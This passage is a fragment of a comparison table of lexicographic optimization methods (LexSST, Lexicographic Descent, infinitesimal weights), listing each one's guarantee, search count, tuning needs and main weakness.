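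| LexSST | Approaches a near-optimal plan, for two ranked costs | 1 long search | A tolerance | No proof for longer rankings |
| Lexicographic Descent | Approaches a stationary point of rule 1 | 1 search with changing weights | A schedule for the weights | Fast separation strands the lower rules; slow separation stays far from strict priority |
| Infinitesimal weights | Best plan, for bounded linear programs | 1, with a special solver | Nothing | Few solvers exist; rounding can break ties wrongly |
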